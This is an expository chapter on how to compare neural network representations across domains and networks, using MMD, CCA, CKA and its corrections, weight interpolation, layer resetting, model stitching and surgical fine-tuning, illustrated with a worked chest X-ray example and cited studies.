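Two networks can make the same predictions from different features, so researchers also compare internal activations, in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a domain comparison, they run one network on source and target images and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are at a given layer. In a network comparison, they run two networks on the same images and measure how differently the networks encode them.

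In a domain comparison, which doesn't require a target network, all activations come from the same neurons. No source image corresponds to any particular target image, so the analyst has to compare the two sets of activations as wholes. In a network comparison, every image produces activations in both networks, but neuron 17 of $f_S$ does not correspond to neuron 17 of $f_T$, and the two layers may have different numbers of neurons.

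### How far apart the domains lie

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average source representation and the average target representation. If $\varphi(x)$ is the representation of input $x$ at the chosen layer, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(S,T)=\Big\|\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i \varphi(x_i^S)-\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_j \varphi(x_j^T)\Big\|.$$

The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. With raw activations, that family contains only linear functions, which can miss a real difference. Suppose a layer of an X-ray network has one neuron for the hospital marker and one for the lung finding, and each is +1 when its cue indicates pneumonia and −1 when it indicates a healthy patient. Both neurons average zero at both hospitals, so MMD is zero. Adding the product of the two neurons as a third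 feature raises MMD to 0.48, because the cues agree in 74% of source images but only 50% of target images. In practice, analysts use a kernel, a function that compares two inputs as if $\varphi$ contained many such products.

MMD also depends on scale. Doubling every activation in a layer doubles the MMD without changing anything that matters, so one should normalise the activations before comparing layers.

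The other common measure applies the domain-classifier test described earlier to a layer's activations instead of the images. The result again depends on the family of functions. With both cues available, the best domain classifier gives 0.24 for half the divergence, but a linear classifier gives only 0.12. The two kinds of image on which the cues disagree lie at opposite corners of a square, so a straight boundary can cut off one kind but not both.

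### Office photographs, by layer and by filter

Early studies of deep networks used a small collection of photographs of 31 kinds of office object, such as keyboards and filing cabinets. Some photographs came from Amazon's website, often with a white background, and others came from a webcam. In *Deep Domain Confusion*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) ran both sets through a network pretrained on ImageNet and computed MMD at its fully connected layers, the last layers, where each neuron takes input from every activation in the previous layer. Of these layers, the seventh had the lowest MMD and the sixth the highest. When they then trained classifiers on each layer's representation with a simple adaptation method, the seventh also gave the highest target accuracy and the sixth the lowest.

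This result came from a single split of the data and only three layers, which a random ranking would order correctly one time in six. Tzeng and colleagues also used MMD to choose the width of an extra layer, from 64 to 4,096 neurons. They chose 256, which was not the most accurate width but avoided the poor results at both extremes. They warned that a network trained to minimize MMD can do so by moving all its representations close together, regardless of what the images show.

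Aljundi and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Lightweight Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Convolutional Filter Reconstruction*, studied the earlier, convolutional layers, which most researchers then considered generic and left unchanged during adaptation. They fine-tuned AlexNet on the Amazon photographs. A filter in the first layer produces a map of 55 by 55 activations, and for each filter they trained a linear classifier to tell source maps from target maps. The targets were the webcam photographs and grey copies of the Amazon photographs, which show exactly the same objects as the originals.

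Aljundi and Tuytelaars found that the domains were further apart in the first layers than in later ones. Within the first layer, the source and target maps matched almost perfectly for some filters and were easy to separate for others. Their explanation is that a filter for edges or colours works on any photograph, so it also picks up the typical edges and colours of each collection. (They write that a bigger error means a bigger divergence, but a domain classifier's error gets smaller as the divergence grows.)

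Part of the contrast between layers may come from the size of the maps. In AlexNet, a first-layer map has 3,025 activations and a third-layer map has 169, so a linear classifier has fewer inputs at the third layer. Better evidence that the early shift matters comes from an experiment in which Aljundi and Tuytelaars re-estimated the output of the most affected first-layer filters from the least affected ones, which improved the network's target accuracy without retraining. Schneider and colleagues later found the largest mismatch in normalisation statistics in both early and late layers, so the depth of the shift varies with the network and the kind of change.

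### Why a large distance need not cause errors

A network can encode a difference between domains that its later layers ignore. Suppose a new hospital prints its name in the corner of each X-ray, and one neuron in the last hidden layer responds to the lettering. A domain classifier can then separate the hospitals perfectly. If the last layer gives that neuron a weight of zero, the lettering does not change any prediction. More generally, if the last layer computes scores $w\cdot\varphi(x)$, shifting the representation by $\delta$ does not change them when $w\cdot\delta=0$. MMD measures the length of $\delta$ without using $w$.

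A small distance is no safer, as the perfectly matched representation that kept only the marker showed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller change in representation did not mean a smaller loss of accuracy in networks that classify satellite and aerial images. The study added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to test images. It then compared each network's representations of the corrupted images and the clean originals using a similarity score called CKA (defined below), which is 1 if the arrangement of the points stays the same. CKA averaged about 0.82 for eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. The first group's representations changed less, but they lost just as much information about the classes. These networks also made more confident errors. Images whose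 representation had moved a lot and which the network misclassified with over 90% confidence made up about 14% of the total, compared with 6% for the other group. The groups are small, and the study used a single random seed.

### Two scores for comparing networks

Let $X$ be a table of the activations of $f_S$ at some layer, with one row per image, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. Let $Y$ be the corresponding table for $f_T$ on the same images.

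Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of neurons in one network that matches a weighted sum in the other as closely as possible:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\;Ys).$$

It then finds the most correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until the smaller layer has no directions left. The similarity is the average of the correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$.

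Replacing $X$ with $XA$, for any invertible matrix $A$, doesn't change the CCA result. This is reasonable in one respect, because the next layer can undo the change by replacing its weights $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, which gives $(XA)(A^{-1}W)=XW$. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that any score with this property is the same for all layers with at least as many neurons as there are images. With four X-rays, two layers are perfectly similar under CCA if each has three neurons whose centred activations are linearly independent, whatever those neurons respond to.

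CCA also weights every direction equally. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared a layer during training with its final state and found that many correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took the directions with these unstable correlations to be noise, and proposed weighting each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for.

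Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching neurons altogether. Within each network, it computes the dot product between the representations of every pair of images, which gives two square tables, $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$. It then measures how well the tables agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

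where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves it unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons. Stretching one direction more than another does change it. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that gradient descent is itself sensitive to such stretching, and that networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions.

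### CKA on four X-rays

Suppose we have one X-ray of each of the four kinds in the running example, and a layer of $f_S$ encodes the marker with strength 2 and the finding with strength 1. An X-ray on which both cues point to pneumonia then has the representation (2, 1). In $f_T$ the strengths are reversed, so the same X-ray has the representation (1, 2). The dot products of its representation with those of all four X-rays, including itself, are as follows for each network.

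| Image | $f_S$ | $f_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 5 | 5 |
| Same marker, other finding | 3 | −3 |
| Other marker, same finding | −3 | 3 |
| Both cues differ | −5 | −5 |

The other three images give the same numbers in a different order, so one row of each table is enough:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{25-9-9+25}{25+9+9+25}=\frac{32}{68}=0.47.$$

CCA gives 1, because rescaling the two neurons turns one representation into the other. CKA is lower because the marker dominates one layer and the finding dominates the other. The CCA score is more relevant to someone who plans to retrain the last layer, since both layers contain both cues. If each layer contained only its dominant cue, both scores would be zero.

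CKA also depends on which images are used to compute it. It is 0.47 when the four kinds of image are equally common, as they are in the target data. For the same pair of layers, it rises to 0.63 on source images, because the cues usually agree there and the two networks group the images in more similar ways.

### Reading a layer profile

A layer profile is the similarity between corresponding layers of two networks, plotted against depth. If the similarity is high for the first four layers and then falls, researchers usually infer that the networks process the images similarly through the fourth layer and differently after it.

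This reading makes sense only if the score can identify corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues tested this on networks trained from different random weights, where each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. CKA passed this test, but earlier scores, including CCA, failed. The researchers also compared networks trained on different datasets and found that the early layers were similar and the later ones were not.

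Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on datasets whose difference was known exactly. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five on the same images with randomly permuted labels, an extreme form of conditional shift. In early layers, networks from different groups were as similar as networks from the same group. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another than to those trained on random labels, as one would expect if only the meaning of the labels had changed.

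Networks that had learned the same random labels were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels. Even the networks trained on true labels differed clearly from one another in the later layers. So a layer profile, like a comparison of predictions, needs a second source network trained with a new seed as a control.

The control should also match the amount of training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived how similar two simple linear networks become when they learn from separate samples of the *same* distribution. With $\alpha$ training examples per input dimension and a signal-to-noise ratio $q$, the correlation between their hidden representations is

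$$\rho=\frac{q}{q+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\qquad(\alpha>1).$$

For $q=1$, this equals 0.90 with ten examples per dimension, 0.50 with two and 0.09 with 1.1. Nonlinear networks on real data showed a similar dip when the training set was about as large as the network could fit exactly. Umar and Laio measured similarity in these networks by checking whether images that are neighbours in one network are also neighbours in the other, because CKA and CCA measure linear correspondences. A target network trained on a few hundred images may therefore differ from the source network simply because the sample is small. More similar networks did not reliably have lower error.

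The measured similarity between networks also depends on which images are used for the comparison. Morcos and colleagues compared networks trained on true labels with one another, and did the same for networks trained on randomized labels. On the training images, the final outputs agreed closely within each group, since every network had fitted its labels. On new images, only the networks trained on true labels still agreed.

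### Similarity inherited from the images

The main objection to CKA is that two networks can score highly just because they received the same images. If two photographs have similar pixels, most networks will give them similar activations in the first layers, and this raises the CKA score between the networks.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 20 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to every weight of a pretrained one. First-layer CKA was 0.99 between the random networks but only 0.95 between the pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although those two should share many low-level features.

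Four X-rays are enough to show that two networks can have a high CKA while using different cues for the diagnosis. Suppose the two images on which the marker and the finding agree are bright and the other two are dark. One network encodes brightness with strength 3 and the marker with strength 1, and uses the marker for the diagnosis. The other encodes brightness with strength 3 and the finding with strength 1, and uses the finding. Their CKA is $81/82$, or about 0.99.

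Cui and colleagues' correction removes the part of each network's table that the images themselves explain. Let $K^0$ be the table of dot products between the raw images. For each network, they fit the table $K$ as a multiple of $K^0$ and keep the remainder:

$$K'=K-\hat a K^0,\qquad \hat a=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

The next step is to drop the negative eigenvalues of $K'$, which makes it a valid table of dot products again, and compute CKA on the result. In the X-ray case, if brightness accounts for all the similarity between the raw images, one table keeps only the marker and the other only the finding, and the score falls from 0.99 to 0. On the 20 photographs, the corrected score was higher for the pretrained and fine-tuned pair (0.72) than for the random networks (0.43), as expected.

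In a larger test of how deep into the network the correction works, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at each of eight blocks of layers. They counted a pair as recognised if its similarity exceeded the 95% range for pairs of random networks, which were copies of the ImageNet network with added noise or shuffled weights. The table gives the share of pairs recognised using each score.

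| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected, noise | Corrected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helps a lot in blocks 3 and 4, but from block 5 on, trained networks are no easier to tell from random ones than without it. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers may really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that the influence of the images at that depth may no longer be a simple multiple of $K^0$ that can be subtracted. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead improved recognition in deep blocks, but it discards everything the two networks had in common up to that point. Either way, a low score in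 a deep layer is weak evidence that two networks differ in a way that matters, since two unrelated random networks may score higher.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether network similarity tracks domain similarity. They fine-tuned one pretrained network separately on several domains and used a domain classifier to measure how similar each domain was to a reference domain. Fine-tuning on a more distant domain should change the network more. For four styles of picture, the rank correlation between domain similarity and network similarity was 0.80 with CKA and 0.90 with corrected CKA. For sentences in four languages, it was −0.36 with CKA, the opposite of the expected direction, and 0.92 with corrected CKA. Each test covered only four domains, but the reversal shows that uncorrected CKA can mislead about transfer between domains.

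Neither CKA nor its corrected version was much use for predicting errors. Cui and colleagues took 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and tested whether the networks less similar to the best one also differed more from it in accuracy on corrupted images. The average rank correlation was 0.139 for CKA and 0.145 for the corrected version.

### Too few images and faint directions

A small number of images also raises CKA. The sum in the numerator includes each image's dot product with itself, which is large in any network, whatever the network has learned. If two unrelated layers with $p$ neurons each produce independent random activations for $n$ images, CKA comes out at about

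$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) between two independent sets of random activations is about 0.98 with 1,000 neurons and 20 images, but about 0.09 with 10,000 images. Some of the 0.99 that Cui and colleagues found for random networks on 20 images may therefore come from the small sample rather than the similarity of the images.

Leaving out the self-pairs removes most of this bias, and the corrected score can range from −1 to 1. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared language model representations and found that adding noise or shuffling the pairing of inputs *raised* the uncorrected CKA.

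The bias can't disappear completely, however. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA is unbiased. They recommend no single score for all purposes, but show that a related distance is easier to estimate:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle K,K\rangle+\langle L,L\rangle-2\langle K,L\rangle,$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the average product of corresponding entries, after dividing each table by its network's number of neurons. This distance has an unbiased estimator, and the rate at which its error shrinks with more images does not depend on how many dimensions the images have. It is also a form of MMD with a quadratic kernel, applied to two populations of neurons instead of two populations of images. Unlike CKA, it changes when one multiplies all of a network's activations by a constant.

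A few high-variance directions can also determine nearly all of the CKA score, and using more images doesn't fix this. Suppose one source network encodes the marker with strength 10 and the finding with strength 1, and another encodes only the marker. Their CKA on the four X-rays is 0.99995, because the finding has a hundredth of the marker's weight in the first network's table of dot products. But retraining the last layer could repair only the first network.

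Lehmann and colleagues found that about 13 directions carried most of the variance in networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, compared with 31 in the others. The first group's higher CKA may therefore partly reflect the small number of directions being compared. For this reason, they also reported how far each image's representation moved and how many directions still carried variance after the corruption.

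### Equivalent networks with a score near zero

Networks that compute the same function can also have almost no similarity under CKA. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove this with a construction that needs only two features and four inputs. Start with a layer that has one neuron for the marker and one for the finding. In network A, replace the marker neuron with $M$ identical copies and divide its outgoing weight equally among them. In network B, do the same with the finding neuron. The next layer receives exactly the same sums as before, so both networks still compute the original function. But copying a neuron $M$ times multiplies its contribution to the table of dot products by $M$, and

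$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

With four copies this is 0.47, the same as for the layers with strengths 2 and 1, because four copies of a neuron count as much as one neuron of twice the strength. With 100 copies it is 0.02, while CCA would still give 1.

The example with 100 identical neurons is artificial, but real layers also devote more neurons to some features than to others, and CKA can't distinguish that from a difference in which features are present. Yamins and Nayebi show that counting each distinct feature once restores a score of 1 for networks that differ only in these neuron counts, if neither network has redundant parts and the task is hard enough to use every feature. They argue more generally that hard tasks have few compact solutions, so well-trained networks should end up alike by most measures.

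If two networks have a CKA score of $c$ on a set of images, one rotation and one overall rescaling are guaranteed to bring the activations of one close to those of the other, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of $1-c$. This bound is loose, because the fourth root is still 0.32 at a score of 0.99. The bound also concerns the total size of the activations, so a faint feature can still be missing, as the lung finding was above.

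### What a profile can establish about a cause

A profile can show that two networks encode a set of images differently by a certain depth, provided the comparison controls for the seed and uses enough images. Computing the profile on both domains is more informative. If the networks agree on source images at every depth but diverge on target images, the cause is probably that the source data did not cover the target. If they diverge in the first layers on target images only, a change in low-level statistics is a plausible cause. A change in what the labels mean should leave the early layers similar and make the later ones differ on both domains, as the random labels did. But reliance on a shortcut can produce the same pattern, so a difference in the later layers doesn't distinguish a network that uses the wrong cue from one that learned an outdated definition of the label.

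The depth at which the representations of $f_S$ and $f_T$ differ does not show which layer to repair. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a difference that begins in the third layer can lower the similarity of every later layer, even if nothing is wrong with those layers. If $f_T$ was fine-tuned from $f_S$, their early layers may be similar because fine-tuning barely changed them, whether or not they suit the target data.

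Of the two source networks, one has discarded the lung finding and the other still encodes it faintly. When each is compared with a target network whose last hidden layer contains only the finding, the first gets a CKA of 0 and the second gets 0.01. No one could tell these scores apart on real data, yet retraining the last layer on target labels would repair only the second network.

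## Freezing, retraining and exchanging parts of the networks

Experiments on parts of the networks can distinguish a source network that has discarded the lung finding from one that still encodes it faintly, which CKA could not do. An analyst freezes a part, retrains it or replaces it with the corresponding part of another network, then measures how the error changes. All of these experiments alter weights, so interpreting them first requires knowing what a difference in weights means.

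### The distance between two networks

Two networks of the same architecture have weight lists of the same length, so the simplest comparison is the distance between them, $\|\theta_S-\theta_T\|$. However, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose the first neuron of an X-ray network carries the marker $m$, the second carries the finding $g$, and the last layer multiplies them by 2.20 and 1.39. Another network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with the last-layer weights swapped to match. Both compute $2.20\,m+1.39\,g$, but the distance between their weight lists is not zero.

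The network halfway between them has a source error of 15%, compared with 10% for the networks at either end. Both of its neurons compute $(m+g)/2$ and both last-layer weights are 1.795, so its output is $1.795\,(m+g)$. This output is zero when the cues disagree, so in those cases its prediction is no better than chance.

The halfway network is one point on the straight line

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_S+\lambda\,\theta_T,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

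A rise in error along this line is called a barrier. If there is no barrier, the two networks lie in the same low-error region, called a basin.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured both distances and barriers. They trained copies of ResNet-50 on four kinds of target image, starting some copies from ImageNet weights and others from random weights.

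| Target images | Distance between two fine-tuned networks | Distance between two networks from random weights | Distance from a fine-tuned network to the ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |

There was no barrier between two fine-tuned networks. For photographs, the error in the region around the pair averaged 21.1% and typically varied by less than half a percentage point. Networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier between them, even when both started from the same random weights.

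The result also held across domains. When one network had been fine-tuned on clip art and another on photographs, networks interpolated between their weights did better than expected, and accuracy peaked midway between the two. A source and a target network fine-tuned from the same starting network can therefore lie in the same loss basin. It then makes sense to compare their weights one by one, probably because fine-tuning roughly preserves each neuron's role.

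Two networks can behave similarly even with a barrier between them. On clip art, two networks trained from random weights made 5,359 errors in common, and 787 and 844 separately. Two fine-tuned networks made 3,165 in common, and 619 and 584 separately. Corrected for accuracy, the overlap $\kappa$ was about 0.77 for the first pair and 0.79 for the second, even though the first pair was more than four times as far apart and had a barrier in between.

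### Shuffled images and reset layers

Starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy on clip art from 57.9% to 74.3%. To find out what the weights had contributed, Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into square blocks, shuffled the blocks and repeated the training. Shuffling small blocks destroys shapes but keeps the overall mix of colours and brightness. They varied the block size from the full 224 by 224 pixels down to a single pixel, and measured the advantage of pretraining as the gain in accuracy divided by the fine-tuned network's accuracy. For unshuffled clip art, this advantage is 22%.

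On photographs and clip art, this advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the networks were reusing visual features. It did not shrink on quick drawings. Pretrained networks also learned at about the same speed at every block size, while networks trained from random weights became much slower. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that low-level statistics account for part of the benefit. The test can't separate the effect of these statistics from an even simpler benefit, such as starting with weights of a convenient size.

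Researchers also reset one module, meaning a layer or small group of layers, to its initial weights and leave the rest of the trained network unchanged. If performance collapses, the module is critical. A fine-tuned network's initial weights are those of the pretrained network, so resetting a module puts its pretrained version into the fine-tuned network.

A finer version of the test also measures how much noise a module tolerates. Let $\theta_i^0$ and $\theta_i^F$ be the initial and final weights of module $i$. The criticality is

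$$\mu_i=\min_{\alpha,\sigma}\ \frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where the minimum covers all pairs for which the network still works after the module has gone only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its final weights and received random noise of size $\sigma$. A module scores high if it needs most of its change and tolerates little noise.

In networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays, modules closer to the output were generally more critical, although the first layer was critical too. The final layer was also critical, but the set-up guaranteed that result. The new task has different classes, so the final layer started from random weights, and resetting it destroys the classifier.

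Resetting one module at a time can also miss a change that two modules share. Suppose the first layer of the X-ray network passes on the marker with strength 1 and the last layer multiplies it by 2.20. Fine-tuning halves both numbers, so the marker's contribution falls to $0.5\times1.10=0.55$, and the finding, which contributes 1.39, now determines the prediction. Resetting either layer alone raises the marker's contribution only to 1.10, so the finding still determines the prediction and neither layer looks critical. Resetting both restores the marker's contribution to 2.20 and returns the target error to 50%.

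### Moving layers to another task

One can also build a new network on top of old layers, instead of putting them back into a finished network. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B.

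If the new network does worse than network B, the obvious explanation is that the copied features are too specific to A. But cutting a network in two may do damage of its own, because its layers were trained to work together. So the researchers ran a control in which the frozen layers came from network B itself. Writing $A_B$ for the accuracy of network B, $A_{B\to B}$ for the control and $A_{A\to B}$ for the transfer, the loss splits into

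$$A_B-A_{A\to B}=\underbrace{(A_B-A_{B\to B})}_{\text{cutting the network}}+\underbrace{(A_{B\to B}-A_{A\to B})}_{\text{features specific to A}}.$$

Network B had an accuracy of 62.5%. The control matched it when the researchers kept one or two layers, did worse with three to six, especially four and five, and nearly matched it again with seven. Training had fitted the middle layers to one another so closely that new upper layers could not relearn the fit. This caused most of the loss in the transferred networks when they were cut after layers three to five, while features specific to the source data caused most of it after layers six and seven. Without the control, an analyst would have attributed all of the loss to the source data, although part of it occurs even when the data stays the same.

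Transfer also worked less well when the tasks were more different. Transferring all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the halves were random, and by about 25 when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. Transferred features still gave higher accuracy than random ones, which performed near chance when used in three or more layers.

When Yosinski and colleagues also trained the copied layers, the loss from splitting the network disappeared, and the transferred networks scored 1.6 points higher on average than network B. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so most of the results come from a few runs. The two tasks also had different classes, which is a larger change than a new hospital or camera.

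### Stitching two trained networks together

In Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, the upper layers learn from scratch and may make up for poor lower ones. Stitching keeps both halves frozen. It joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with a single small trainable layer $s$, usually a linear one, which translates between their representations. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the resulting rise in error the stitching penalty. For the lower layers of $f_S$ and the upper layers of $f_T$, tested on the target, it is

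$$\min_{s}\ R_T\big(f_T^{>\ell}\circ s\circ f_S^{\le\ell}\big)-R_T(f_T),$$

where $\ell$ is the layer after which one makes the cut.

Stitching distinguishes the two source networks that CKA could not. If the last hidden layer of $f_S$ no longer contains the finding, no stitching layer can recover it, so the stitched network has a target error of 50% and the penalty is 30 points. If the layer encodes the finding faintly, the stitching layer amplifies it and the penalty is zero. Repeating the test at every depth shows where the finding was lost, because the penalty jumps from 0 to 30 points at that layer. Retraining only a linear classifier at each depth is a less reliable way to locate that layer, since an early layer may contain the finding in a form that needs several more layers to decode.

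Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks that differed only in their random seed, and the penalty was at most about 3 points. It was at most about 5 points when they stitched a network trained with labels to one trained without. The CKA of such pairs varied widely and was sometimes close to zero. As a check, they stitched an untrained lower half to a trained upper half, which gave a high penalty, especially at deeper cuts. Retraining *all* the upper layers was a much weaker test, because it could fail to distinguish a trained lower half from a random one.

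*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) helps explain why CKA and stitching can disagree. It gives a theoretical upper bound on the error after stitching, based on kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. Close alignment should therefore mean that stitching works, but stitching can also work when alignment is poor. For example, the two X-ray layers with strengths 2 and 1 have a CKA of 0.47 but can be stitched perfectly.

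A successful stitch does not prove that the joined layers hold similar representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined late layers of one small network to much earlier layers of another and got high accuracy. Layers so far apart should not hold the same representation, so they suspect that the stitching layer learns to produce some other input that makes the upper layers give the right answers.

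The X-ray example allows this. If the source network encodes only the marker and the upper layers of the target network use only the finding, the stitching layer can feed the marker to those upper layers in place of the finding on *source* images. The stitched network then has an error of 10%, against 20% for $f_T$ itself, so the penalty is −10 points even though the two networks share no cue. On target images the same pair has a penalty of 30 points, so one should stitch on the domain where the failure occurs. Limiting the stitching layer matters too. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires that it add no capacity beyond that of the two partial networks, but even a linear layer can substitute the marker for the finding.

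### Freezing parts of a translation network

TETRA's transplants need a phrase table, so for neural translation, *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation* (Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2018) used larger parts. Each network had five parts: the input-word vectors, an encoder that reads the sentence, a decoder that writes the translation, the vectors for words already written, and an output layer that scores the next word. The researchers trained the networks on film subtitles, adding news and parliamentary text for German and Russian, then continued training on patent abstracts.

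The experiment froze one of the network's five parts and retrained the other four to test whether the adaptation needs that part to change. It also did the reverse, retraining one part and freezing the other four, to test whether changing that part is enough by itself.

For German, the two tests give opposite impressions of the encoder's importance. Retraining only the encoder raised BLEU by 20.1 points, 3.8 less than retraining the whole network. Freezing the encoder and retraining the rest gave a score only 0.9 points below full retraining, though this was the largest loss from freezing any one part. Since the encoder and the other parts can largely compensate for one another, it makes little sense to assign each part a share of the improvement.

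The Korean network was a harder case, with a BLEU of only 2.7 on patents before adaptation. Adapting the whole network raised this by 24.2 points. Freezing the decoder reduced that gain by 3.8 points, the encoder by 3.3, the input-word vectors by 1.7 and the output layer by 1.5, all small losses by comparison. A plausible reason for the difference from German is that a poor source network needs more change than the four unfrozen parts can provide, but the much smaller Korean dataset could also explain it.

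How far a part's weights move is an unreliable guide to its importance. When Thompson and colleagues retrained the German encoder alone, its weights moved more than five times as far as in joint training. The vectors for written words in Korean showed the largest increase, moving almost fourteen times as far when trained alone, and further than any other part. They were also the least able to adapt the network, so a part may move a long way because it is badly placed to correct the error.

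To compare the changes on a common scale, the researchers added random noise to each part of the network, equal in size to that part's change in joint training. The noise lowered BLEU by 3.0 points in the German output layer, 0.8 in the encoder and 0.1 in the input-word vectors. They infer that the adapted network stays close to the original. But random noise understates the effect a change of that size can have, because training changes the parameters in a particular direction rather than a random one.

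### Retraining one block at a time

Retraining almost any part of the German network let it adapt, but the choice of part matters more in image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large source set, then retrained one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set, with the rest frozen.

| Shift | Unadapted | All layers retrained | Best single block | Where it lies |
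|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images, CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Corrupted images, ImageNet | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| New subtypes, 17 classes | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| New subtypes, 30 classes | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| Reversed labels, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last |
| Birds on rare backgrounds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last |
| Hair colour, celebrities | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last |

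In the two sets with new subtypes, the classes stay the same but their members change, so the class "vegetables" might contain different vegetables in the target. The reversed labels replace each class number $y$ with $9-y$. The last two rows fit the earlier finding that retraining the last layer is enough when a pretrained network gives a shortcut too much weight.

Retraining one block beat retraining the full network every time, but some of the margins are tiny. For the 17 classes, the difference of 0.4 points is within the standard error. The location of the best block is better evidence than the margins, because it follows the same pattern within each type of shift.

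Two natural shifts were a harder test because nobody had designed them to affect one level of the network. The network here was a transformer with one embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, followed by eleven attention blocks and a classifier.

| Retrained part | Tissue slides, new hospital | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
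| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the results on tissue slides to lighting and those on satellite images to the shape and spacing of buildings in different regions. Both explanations are reasonable, though they came after the results. The results also varied across three seeds, with a standard deviation for the last three blocks of 2.6 points on satellite images and 4.1 on tissue slides. Retraining only the last layer still gained about 4 points on the slides, so retraining a part far from the best one can repair some of the error.

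### Why early layers suit some shifts and late layers others

A network with two layers is enough to show the effect. Let

$$f(x)=v\,\max(0,\,Bx),$$

with a single input $x$, first-layer weight $B$ and last-layer weight $v$. On the source, all inputs are positive and the label equals the input, so $B=1$ and $v=1$ make no errors.

Suppose a faulty sensor reverses the sign of every target input, while the labels stay the same. The hidden neuron then outputs 0 for every target input. No value of $v$ can help, because the last layer no longer receives any information about the input. Setting $B=-1$ fully repairs the network.

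Suppose the inputs are as before and the *labels* change sign. With $v=1$ the output can never be negative, so no value of $B$ can fix the network, but setting $v=-1$ does.

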